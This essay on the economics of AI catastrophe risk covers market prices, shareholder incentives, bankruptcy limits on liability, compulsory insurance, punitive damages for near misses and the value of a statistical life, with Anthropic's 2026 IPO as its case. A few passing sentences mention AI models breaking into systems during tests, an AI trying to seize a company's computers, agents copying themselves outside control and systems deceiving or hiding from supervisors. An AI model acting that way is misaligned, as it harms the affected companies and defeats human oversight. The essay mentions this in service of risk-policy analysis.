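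The yield on Anthropic's debt gives a loose upper limit on the extinction risk its lenders expect. According to thezvi, its junior bonds yielded around 8.5% in autumn 2026. If that whole yield compensated lenders for extinction risk, and none of it for inflation, default or impatience, it would cover a risk of about 8% a year. The risk lenders expect is presumably far smaller.

### What prices imply about smaller disasters

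Nobody can collect on a bet on extinction, so the economist Robin Hanson looked at disasters that would leave some investors alive to be paid. In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, published on Overcoming Bias, he used a model by Pindyck and Wang, who inferred the likelihood of economic shocks from American financial and economic data for 1947 to 2008. Their estimates imply a 57% chance, over 50 years, of a shock that destroys at least 15% of the country's capital. Hanson applied the same formula to larger shocks and calculated a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of losing more than half of all capital over two centuries.

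Hanson accepts that markets would not price extinction itself, but he asks how likely extinction can be if investors see almost no chance of losing 95% of all capital. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who sees extinction as the extreme end of a range that includes recessions and wars. It is weaker against concerns about loss of control over AI, which could go from almost no damage to total damage without intermediate stages. Hanson acknowledges that the formula would miss very large disasters that follow a different pattern from small ones. His figures also depend heavily on the data. When the estimate is based on historical economic contractions, the chance of losing half of all capital over two centuries rises to 85%, though the chance of losing 95% is still one in a million.

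### AI shares as insurance against AI

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives a reason why AI shares might be expensive even if investors fear AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. His preface lists its flaws, including an incorrect proposition about when households would block AI development. The pricing results discussed here come from a different part of the paper.

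The model has a yearly chance p of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. In a survivable singularity, the economy grows by 50%, but the portion going to ordinary households halves, so their consumption falls by 25%. AI companies pay out a larger portion of all dividends. Their stocks therefore do well when households most need money, so households pay extra for them, as they would for insurance. The founders' private stakes would protect households better, but households cannot buy them. A fraction ξ of singularities kill everyone, and then no stock pays anything.

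The table gives share prices as a multiple of yearly dividends. The first and last rows come from putting extreme values into Chen's formula, and he reports the others.

| Chance of a singularity each year | Fraction that cause extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 1% | 100% | 8.6 | 8.6 |

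If every singularity caused extinction, AI shares and other shares would both lose about a tenth of their value compared with a world without singularities, and the ratio between them would not change. This is the cancellation from the pricing equation. In the middle rows, though, extinction risk does affect the ratio. When the fraction of singularities that are fatal falls from 20% to zero, AI shares gain 29% and other shares gain 11%. AI shares gain more because people now survive the singularities that would have been fatal, so they are alive to own shares in more of the futures where AI companies prosper.

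Shareholders in this model would reward a developer for making a powerful AI system survivable but punish it for not building the system. Suppose 20% of singularities are fatal and developers slow down enough to halve the annual chance of a singularity, from 1% to 0.5%. The annual extinction risk also halves, from 0.2% to 0.1%, but AI shares lose a third of their value. A developer should therefore expect its share price to do worse if it reduces risk through delay than if it does so through better engineering.

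AI shares work as insurance only if people survive, AI companies keep paying dividends, and courts still enforce shareholders' claims. The insurance would fail if a pandemic bankrupted the developer responsible, or if an AI system took permanent control and ignored property rights. Chen's model leaves out both cases. In either one, AI shares would collapse when households were also in trouble, which gives investors a reason to pay less for them.

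### What diversified shareholders gain

Extinction would destroy every asset, so a developer that prevents it also benefits the owners of all other assets. If private wealth worldwide is $500 trillion, a round figure for illustration, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about $5 trillion to all asset owners combined. The owners of a $1 trillion developer get $10 billion of that, or one part in 500. The $5 trillion leaves out most of what people would lose. If each life is valued at $10 million, the same cut is worth $34 trillion to the US population alone.

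A one-point cut in extinction risk benefits an investor who owns a little of everything and a founder whose fortune is in one company equally, in proportion to their wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The cut is worth 1% of that to them, or $1.5 billion. Someone with $100,000 in an index fund gains $1,000, also 1%.

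They differ in how much of the cost they bear. Let W be a shareholder's wealth, f the fraction of it invested in the developer, and V the value of the developer. Safety spending of x that cuts extinction risk by Δ brings this shareholder a gain of ΔW and costs them xfW/V. They favour the spending if

x < ΔV/f.

A founder whose entire wealth is in a $1 trillion developer has f = 1 and would support spending up to $10 billion for a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk. An index investor with 1% of her savings in the developer would support spending up to $1 trillion, the company's entire value, because losing it would cost her 1% of her wealth and the lower risk would raise her expected wealth by the same amount.

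Common owners, meaning investors who hold shares in many companies, in theory have a reason to restrain a company that harms the others in their portfolio, because they bear the loss themselves. Extinction is an extreme case of such harm. But common owners also hold the companies that would profit from using AI, which gives them a reason to oppose delay. If AI is going to add one percentage point a year to the growth of all asset values, a year's delay would cost them about 1% of their wealth, the same as they would gain from cutting extinction risk by one percentage point. They would support the delay only if it cut the risk by more than that. Common owners should therefore be much keener than founders to spend the developer's money on reducing risk, but not necessarily to slow AI down across the whole industry.

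Public shareholders have little power to get what they want from AI developers. At Anthropic, the founders' special share outvotes all the public shareholders combined. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that even after this share lapses, taking back the board seats filled by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would require 85% of all ordinary voting shares. It also notes that at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg casts about 61% of the votes, all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026. Lenders may have more influence, since they can negotiate reporting duties and veto rights before they lend. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing power, and if it needs to borrow for this, its lenders could ask for safety conditions.

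Diversified investors also have a weak motive to organise. This is again a public-good problem, because a fund that paid for a campaign to make a developer safer would share the benefit with every competing fund and all homeowners. The campaign would not help the fund outperform its competitors either, because extinction risk cancels out of relative prices.

### What investors said and did in autumn 2026

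In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI developers were gambling with people's lives. Such warnings worried few investors, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" and said the question didn't generally come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. He thought the danger, if anything, helped AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. This mechanism differs from Chen's, but it also implies that shares in companies that develop a frightening technology can be expensive.

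Two investors disagreed, and both described losses that shareholders would be alive to bear. Paul Kedrosky told Axios that talk of doom could backfire if it led the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute the other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said he was far less worried about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

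Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it sells shares (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus includes little about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus is meant to tell buyers what they themselves could lose, which is V, but most of the damage from a catastrophe falls under H.

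Despite the warning, Anthropic had orders for roughly six times as many shares as it was selling by the fourth day of meetings with investors, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* reports that large institutions had two main questions about the company's future: whether it could keep its lead over Google and other rivals, and whether Claude could attract office workers who don't write code. Strong demand doesn't prove that these buyers thought extinction unlikely, because refusing to buy the shares would not have protected them from it.

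Buyers' valuations of Anthropic changed during the autumn, seemingly for mostly commercial reasons. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, and at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month. The range fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after a sharp drop in technology shares on 5 November. Buyers were more optimistic again by the time trading began on 19 November. After a high opening, the shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The main American indexes fell more than 2% that day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion based on the shares outstanding and $1.75 trillion including employees' stock options and similar claims, according to The National's *Anthropic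 shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

At that price, a one-point cut in extinction risk would be worth about a dollar a share. The shares fell by more than $14 between the open and close on the first day, so even investors who noticed such a cut and believed it was real would struggle to see its effect on the price.

Little is known about how share prices respond to AI accidents. In 2026 AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests, among other incidents described in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, and there appears to be no published measurement of how the incidents affected their value. The nearest comparison is with commercial news, when prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% after it reported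 disappointing third-quarter growth, according to thezvi. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can measure the response to the next accident, but a fall in the shares would be hard to interpret. Investors might be expecting lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, all of which can hurt a developer without any change in extinction risk.

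## How bankruptcy limits what a developer can lose

Victims of an AI catastrophe can make a developer's owners pay only if courts still exist. Courts would exist after a survivable catastrophe, but the victims of the $13 trillion pandemic in the earlier example would recover at most a tenth of their losses from Anthropic. Its shareholders would lose no more if the pandemic were twice as bad.

### The judgment-proof problem

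Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he cannot pay what a court orders him to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects the precautions people take. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if he had caused $30,000 of harm. He therefore takes only as much care as the smaller accident would justify.

Let A be a firm's assets and D the damage from an accident. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm it causes however careful it was, the firm chooses its spending x to minimise

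x + δ(x) · min(D, A).

If the firm's assets A are smaller than the damage D, it stops adding care where −δ'(x)A = 1. This is the owners' condition from the baseline model, with A as the private stake. A firm with very few assets takes no care, and firms with more assets take more care, up to the point where they can pay for the damage in full.

Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety once the plant is running. It may also build a plant that should not be built, because it weighs the profits against a possible loss of $100 million rather than billions. An AI developer likewise decides how carefully to test a model and whether to release it.

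The limit on losses also removes any financial reason to make a very large catastrophe smaller. A safeguard that would reduce the damage from a cyberattack from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save a company's owners nothing if either amount would bankrupt the company.

### A $5 trillion cyberattack

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, imagined someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He valued Anthropic at $800 billion, so a lawsuit over the attack would leave it deeply insolvent. He concluded that developers have little incentive to prevent such attacks if prevention costs them anything now. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) replied that the incentive is considerable but smaller than it should be, and tried to measure it with a model simple enough to check by hand. Baker is a software architect with a long-standing interest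 in economics, according to his Indie Hackers profile.

He gives the attack a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so the expected loss to society is $500 million. He limits the company's loss to $400 billion, half its value, because much of that value is goodwill and a claim that large would bankrupt the company. The company's expected loss is then $40 million.

Baker also considers the case where the first dollars of safety spending reduce risk more than later ones. His results fit a curve on which every $20 million spent divides the risk by ten. The company spends $13.3 million, but spending $35.2 million would be best for society. After the company spends its $13.3 million, its remaining expected loss is $8.7 million, and society's is 12.5 times as large, or about $109 million. Baker gives $122 million, apparently because he added the company's $13.3 million in spending. Spending another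 $21.9 million would prevent about $100 million of expected damage.

The $400 billion limit is a more serious mistake. Shareholders lose the whole $800 billion if the company fails, whether the money goes to victims or disappears along with the company's reputation. The limit may be a reasonable guess at what victims could collect, but it understates what shareholders could lose. Using $800 billion instead raises the company's spending to $19.3 million and halves the expected damage that remains.

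| What the company counts as its loss | Safety spending | Remaining chance of the attack | Remaining expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million |
| $400 billion (Baker's limit) | $13.3 million | 1 in 46,000 | $109 million |
| $800 billion (the whole company) | $19.3 million | 1 in 92,000 | $54 million |
| $5 trillion (all the damage) | $35.2 million | 1 in 576,000 | $8.7 million |

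Baker's lower figure would be right if the owners could save half their money. A government might bail out a developer it considered too important to lose, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists among the reasons firms might take too little care. The owners might also have paid themselves large dividends before the attack, or put the riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets.

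Bankruptcy also affects which safety measures a developer chooses. Suppose the $800 billion company can afford only one of two safeguards. One removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5 trillion attack, and the other removes a 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident that costs $800 billion. The first is worth $500 million to society and the second $160 million. To the owners, they are worth $80 million and $160 million, so the owners choose the second even though it is worth less to society.

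A government could order the company to spend more, but the company might spend that money badly. Baker considers a case in which each compelled dollar does only half as much good as a voluntary one. Even then, adding $19.8 million to the initial $19.3 million would reduce the expected damage by $37 million.

Courts can restore some of the incentive to take care by changing the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law required. Taking the required care therefore removes its liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Shavell shows that this can lead a firm to take full care even if its assets would not cover the damage.

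The $800 billion company, however, would still choose to be negligent, because meeting the legal standard would cost it $35.2 million, while spending $19.3 million and accepting an expected loss of $8.7 million would cost it $28 million. On Baker's curve, the owners would comply only if they had at least $1.84 trillion to lose, or 37% of the damage. Anthropic's first-day closing value of $1.27 trillion falls short of that. A court would also have to know what counts as adequate care, which is hard to determine when AI developers themselves disagree about it. A developer that met the standard would pay nothing for any remaining harm, so it could still release models that do more harm than good.

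### When a firm near bankruptcy takes too much care

Shavell assumes that care takes effort but doesn't reduce the firm's assets. A developer, however, mostly pays for safety with money. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) found that when a firm that might go bankrupt spends money on care, it can take too much care as well as too little.

*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives a simpler version of his model. A firm that spends x on safety has A − x left for its victims, so it minimises x + δ(x)(A − x). It stops spending at the same point as owners who count only the states in which the firm survives, with A in place of V. It also gets the same discount on safety, here because any money it didn't spend would go to the victims after an accident.

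Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and already takes the level of care that is best for society, where one more dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected damage. If the firm has $900 billion left, it can pay for only 90% of the damage, so the extra dollar saves it 90 cents on average. The dollar costs it only 80 cents on average, because there is a 20% chance that the money would have gone to the victims anyway. The firm therefore spends too much on care. With $700 billion left, the extra dollar would save it only 70 cents, so it would spend too little.

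A firm therefore overspends only if its remaining assets are worth roughly between (1 − δ)D and D. In Ball's cyberattack, the risk is 1 in 10,000, so the company would overspend only if it had almost exactly $5 trillion. With $800 billion, it gains only 16 cents from each dollar of damage it prevents, while each dollar it spends on prevention costs it more than 99 cents. Beard's result would matter for an AI developer that was quite likely to cause an accident costing about as much as the company is worth, but it offers little reassurance about a rare accident that costs several times more.

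Beard also found that richer firms are not always more careful. In Miceli and Segerson's version, a firm that becomes rich enough to pay its victims in full loses the discount, and its spending on care drops back to the efficient level. A firm takes no care at all if it has so little money that suing it would cost more than the victims could recover. A small startup that releases a dangerous model could be in this position, but the largest developers are not.

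### Evidence from oil wells and nuclear plants

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) tests the theory on oil and gas producers in Texas. A small producer could abandon its wells and go bankrupt, leaving the state to clean up. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, which is a promise by a third party to pay if the producer doesn't. Boomhower used state records to compare producers before and after the change. About 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and the small producers that remained did less environmental damage. The requirement had little effect on large producers' output, since they could already pay for most of the harm they might do.

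The largest AI developers resemble the small producers in this respect, because the incentive depends on how a firm's assets compare with the damage it could do. But Texas had long experience of what it costs to plug an abandoned well, and nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. The study is therefore better evidence that bankruptcy makes firms careless than that a bond would work for AI.

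American law limits nuclear operators' liability, in addition to the limit that bankruptcy sets. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant carries private insurance and, after a large accident, the owners of all reactors contribute to a common fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for damage beyond that. The limit spares operators the cost of insuring against larger accidents, a saving that the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 at about $600,000 a year per reactor. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had estimated it at more than $20 million.

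The estimates differ so much largely because they depend on the chance of accidents that have never happened in the United States. Any estimate of what limited liability is worth to an AI developer would have the same weakness. Neither figure shows whether operators take less care because of the limit. Such an effect would be hard to detect because government inspectors enforce so many of the industry's precautions.

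CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for AI losses too large for private insurers. Government money would help victims, but it would not make developers more careful unless they paid for it according to the risk they create.

### Compulsory insurance

A bankrupt developer cannot pay its victims. Insurance offers a way to charge a developer for harm that would exceed its assets, because it pays the premium before the harm occurs, while it is still solvent.

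Few developers would voluntarily buy enough liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 claim spends seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A firm that cares only about its average profit would buy no insurance.

Suppose the law required the company in Ball's example to insure against the full $5 trillion. If the insurer could see how much the company spent on safety and set the premium accordingly, the premium would be $500 million if the company spent nothing and $8.7 million if it spent $35.2 million. The company would choose to spend $35.2 million, which is also the best amount for society. The premium would also make the company pay for the remaining risk, giving it a reason not to release a model whose benefits were too small to justify that risk.

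If the insurer could not see the company's precautions, full insurance would make things worse. The premium would be the same however careless the company was, and the insurer would pay all the claims. Apart from the damage to its reputation, the company would have no reason to spend anything on precautions, and society's expected loss would return to $500 million. Shavell also distinguishes between insurers that can and cannot observe precautions in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), and warns that financial requirements can shut out firms that have few assets but would do more good than harm.

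Insurers can limit the problem by inspecting a developer, refusing to cover it until it adopts certain safeguards, or making it pay the first part of any claim. If a developer had to pay until it ran out of money, and the insurer paid only the rest, the developer would have about as much reason to be careful as it had without insurance. Inspecting an AI developer would be difficult, though, because checking whether a safety team had enough time to test a model is much harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers.

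*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours requiring developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks only, ideally from a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected. The proposal bars pure captives, which are insurers owned by the firm they insure, because a developer that insures itself with its own money has no more to lose than before. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might benefit from such a requirement, although it did not fund his research.

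The larger difficulty is finding anyone able to pay. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to provide matching cover after a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk in a prospectus, but insurers' behaviour supports this warning. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, though startups and specialist insurers see this as an opportunity. EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high.

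A small insurance policy would do very little against a $5 trillion attack. If insurers offered the $800 billion company $50 billion of cover and priced it perfectly, the company would increase its safety spending from $19.3 million to $19.8 million. Raising that spending to $35.2 million would require $4.2 trillion of cover. A small policy could still be useful if it paid for inspections that the company would not have arranged itself, or if it made smaller accidents less common.

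Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money than insurers hold in reserve, because they would draw on the world's capital markets. Investors in such a bond receive a high yield but lose their money if a particular disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds whose price depends on each developer's safety practices. But the buyers would face the same problem of judging precautions from outside, and an AI catastrophe would probably also hurt their other investments, so they would want a high return.

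Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes making all frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company could not pay for (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Victims would recover more, and the companies would have a reason to monitor one another. However, the company that caused the catastrophe would lose no more than it would now, since it would already lose everything. It would take extra care only if its competitors pressured it to, and each of them might prefer to leave the monitoring to the others.

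### Charging for near misses

Some harms would leave nobody able to collect damages, however rich the developer is. The law professor Gabriel Weil calls them "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Extinction is the clearest example, but the term also covers the collapse of the courts and losses too large for anyone to insure. Weil wants courts to make developers pay damages for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them.

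If an AI system tries to take control of a company's computers and its operators stop it after it has done some damage, the company can sue for that damage. Under Weil's proposal, the company could also receive punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, for the much worse outcome the developer risked. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of a system that created a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. The developer would owe one millionth of the value that extinction would destroy, divided among the cases in which related harm occurred.

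The formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the total expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation. CP/CT divides N among plaintiffs according to the size of their losses. EP/EA adjusts the award for how closely the plaintiff's kind of harm is connected with the larger risk, so a plaintiff whose injury had little to do with the danger of extinction would get little or nothing extra.

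If the scheme worked perfectly, it would move the whole of H into V. But bankruptcy limits punitive damages just as it limits compensation. If we count only American lives, valued at $3,400 trillion, a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $3.4 billion. Anthropic could easily pay that, but it would pay only if a near miss occurred. If the chance of a near miss was 1%, the award would have to be $340 billion for the expected payment to be $3.4 billion. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $34 trillion, far more than the company has.

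Let q be the chance of a near miss and δ the chance of extinction. The necessary award is δH/q, and the developer can pay it only if

q/δ ≥ H/A.

With H at $3,400 trillion and A at $1.27 trillion, near misses must be about 2,700 times as likely as extinction for Weil's scheme to charge a developer in full. If the extinction risk is 1 in 1 million, a near miss needs a chance of about 1 in 370, which is possible. If the extinction risk is 1%, as in Jones's baseline, the expected loss is $34 trillion, which Anthropic could not pay even if a near miss were certain. The scheme can therefore charge in full for small risks of extinction but not for the large ones that worry people most. It would still strengthen the developer's incentives in those cases, because a near miss that would otherwise cost it a few million dollars could bankrupt it.

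American law would also have to change. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so the punitive award for a near miss that did $100 million of harm would usually have to be below $1 billion.

Developers might also respond by preventing near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, a developer could block the particular commands its systems used in earlier break-ins, and so pay for fewer accidents, while a more capable system could still hide what it was doing. Weil acknowledges this danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This restriction is sensible, but a court would have to decide which precautions would have prevented a catastrophe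 that never happened. It would also have to estimate δ, and expert witnesses' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. Very large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which safety researchers need to know about.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers before any accident occurs. They would have to buy indemnity from the government, for a fee based on the risk each one creates. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This gives respondents a reason to report what they really think. Trout argues that the scheme would lead to less litigation than Weil's and give developers a clearer signal.

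A yearly fee has a large advantage over an award after a near miss, because the developer pays even in years when nothing goes wrong. For a 1 in 1 million annual risk of extinction, it would pay $3.4 billion a year on the same valuation of American lives. But no accident ever shows whether the experts estimated the risk correctly. For the fee to encourage a particular precaution, they must also be able to tell how much it lowers the risk. If they agreed that a developer was dangerous but ignored its new monitoring system when they set the fee, the fee would give the developer no reason to install the system. A high enough fee might still persuade it to delay the model.

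### Why nobody can collect after an existential catastrophe

A law that made developers liable for extinction would not by itself increase what they stand to lose, even if they had unlimited money, because nobody would be left to sue. If people survived but permanently lost control to AI systems, they might be unable to enforce a judgment.

Ordinary insurance has the same gap, even though developers pay premiums before any harm occurs. A private insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, and it would never pay a claim for extinction. Competition between insurers would therefore push the price of extinction cover towards zero. Insurers would also have no financial reason to check for dangers that could cause extinction but no smaller disaster. A government fee could include the risk of extinction, because the government can charge for harm to the public whether or not it expects to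 pay claims.

Liability for smaller catastrophes can still lower the chance of extinction if the same precautions help against both. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits over cyberattacks might monitor its AI agents more closely, and the monitoring might also catch an agent copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Other precautions are much less likely to help against both. A filter that stops people from getting help with designing a virus could save a developer from ruinous claims after a pandemic, but it would do little to stop an AI system from deceiving the people supervising it.

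## How private and social values of reducing the risk of death differ

A government that wanted to charge a developer for the risk of extinction would need to put a price on the lives at stake. At $10 million per life, the US population alone would be valued at $3,400 trillion. The $10 million figure comes mainly from the wages of people with dangerous jobs, and applying it to a whole population needs justification. There are reasons to think the total is too low or too high, and a few of them could change it by a factor of ten or more.

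### Where the $10 million comes from

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from how people trade money against small risks, because a person would presumably pay everything they have to avoid certain death. Suppose two jobs differ only in that one causes one extra death per 10,000 workers each year and has to pay $1,400 a year more to attract people. Ten thousand workers together accept $14 million for one extra expected death, so their VSL is $14 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, which researchers have to adjust for, and people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than others do.

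Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags give similar evidence, and in surveys people say what they would pay to reduce a risk. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys. Surveys can cover dangers that no job involves, but people often say they would pay about the same for a large cut in risk as for a small one. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* draws on more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries.

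Older methods valued a life at what the person would have earned. Theodore Bergstrom's *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?* (1982) shows that the VSL is higher than this under reasonable assumptions. Forty years of earning $85,000 a year, roughly American GDP per person, adds up to $3.4 million, about a third of the usual VSL.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year, currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and inflation and higher incomes account for the whole increase. When it was $13.2 million, the department told analysts to test values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million to account for uncertainty, according to the FAA, the American aviation regulator. At $14.2 million each, the total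 for 340 million Americans is about $4,800 trillion.

The Department of Transportation assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, a rule it adopted in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013). Its earlier *Revised Departmental Guidance* (2011) had assumed that a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by only 0.55%. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023) gives a range of 0.5% to 1% from published research. (The date on the slides must be a mistake, since they discuss Jones's 2025 paper.) At 1%, someone with ten times the income would pay ten times as much for the same cut in risk, and at 0.5%, about three times as much. American agencies nevertheless apply the same figure to rich and poor citizens.

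The evidence on age is thinner. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recommended a higher VSL for children in its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), after proposing one twice the adult figure. The CPSC (2026) withdrew this guidance in February 2026 and said that it had double-counted children's lives. According to the withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2026), one critic had pointed out that the evidence came from just five articles based on four surveys, and another, the Vanderbilt law professor W. Kip Viscusi, had seen "no sound rationale" for the approach.

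Viscusi objected just as firmly in January 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting any dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. He had helped develop the government's method more than four decades earlier, and he warned that the change would undermine the case for all health and safety rules (Carrier Management, 2026). The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public false precision, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits (ABC News, 2026).

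### Adding up a risk that everyone shares

Unlike a bike helmet, which protects only its wearer, a lower chance of extinction is a public good, so its value is the sum of what each person would pay for it. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) proves that if people are selfish, a public project can leave everyone better off exactly when this sum exceeds the cost. When it does, the government can charge each person a little less than the project is worth to them and still cover the cost.

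At a VSL of $10 million, a safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 to each American and $3.4 billion to all of them together. If it costs $2 billion, each could pay about $6 for a benefit worth $10.

The $3,400 trillion is therefore a price per unit of risk. Nobody could pay the full amount, which is more than a hundred years of American GDP. Like the VSL, it applies only to small changes in probability, because a ten-percentage-point change would mean charging every American $1 million.

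At Anthropic's first-day closing price, its shareholders would gain about $1.3 million from the same one-in-a-million cut in risk, not counting what they would pay to reduce their own risk of death. The company takes the other $3.4 billion into account only if it has some further reason to. A law could impose a fee or require the safeguard. A lender or a large customer could require the safeguard in a contract. The founders could also choose to pay for it because they care about the people it would protect.

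Shulman and Thornley note that executive orders have required American agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since the Reagan administration, and that courts have struck down rules when agencies gave the results too little weight. A rule that made developers buy the $2 billion safeguard would easily pass a cost-benefit test. But if the responsible agency treated extinction the way the EPA now treats air pollution, it would count the $2 billion cost but put no dollar value on the lives the safeguard could save.

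The sum also counts only Americans, although extinction would kill everyone. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so valuing each life at $10 million would multiply the total by about 24. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, the multiple is about four, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. The lower figure is closer to what people could pay, but it values the life of a person in a poor country at a small fraction of an American's, which many people would find hard to accept.

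### Whether caring about other people raises the total

Most people would also pay something to keep others alive, but adding that to the sum can be a mistake. Bergstrom illustrates this with two flatmates, Alice and Bob, who can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. It has a study worth $100 a month to Alice and a lounge worth $100 to Bob. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have the extra room. The benefits seem to add up to $300, so they take the flat and split the extra rent. But each is now paying $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Both are worse off, and because they care about each other, each is also hurt by the other's loss.

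Their mistake was to count the pleasure each takes in the other's room but not the regret each feels about the other's rent. The same happens with any number of people. Let b be what a project is worth to a person for selfish reasons and t the tax that person pays for it. Suppose each of n people values a dollar of anyone else's net gain at a. One person's total gain is

(b − t) + a × (everyone else's b − t).

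Adding this up over all n people gives

(1 + a(n − 1)) × (total benefits − total taxes).

Altruism makes the first factor larger, but it cannot turn a loss into a gain. Bergstrom argued in 1982 that if people care about others' overall welfare, the right total is still the sum of what each person would pay for their own safety. Andersson and Lindberg (2009) note that this result also holds for people Jones-Lee called pure paternalists, who use their own tastes to judge how others should trade money against safety.

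It fails if people care about others' safety and not about their money. Everyone else's taxes then drop out of the first expression, and the total becomes

(1 + a(n − 1)) × total benefits − total taxes.

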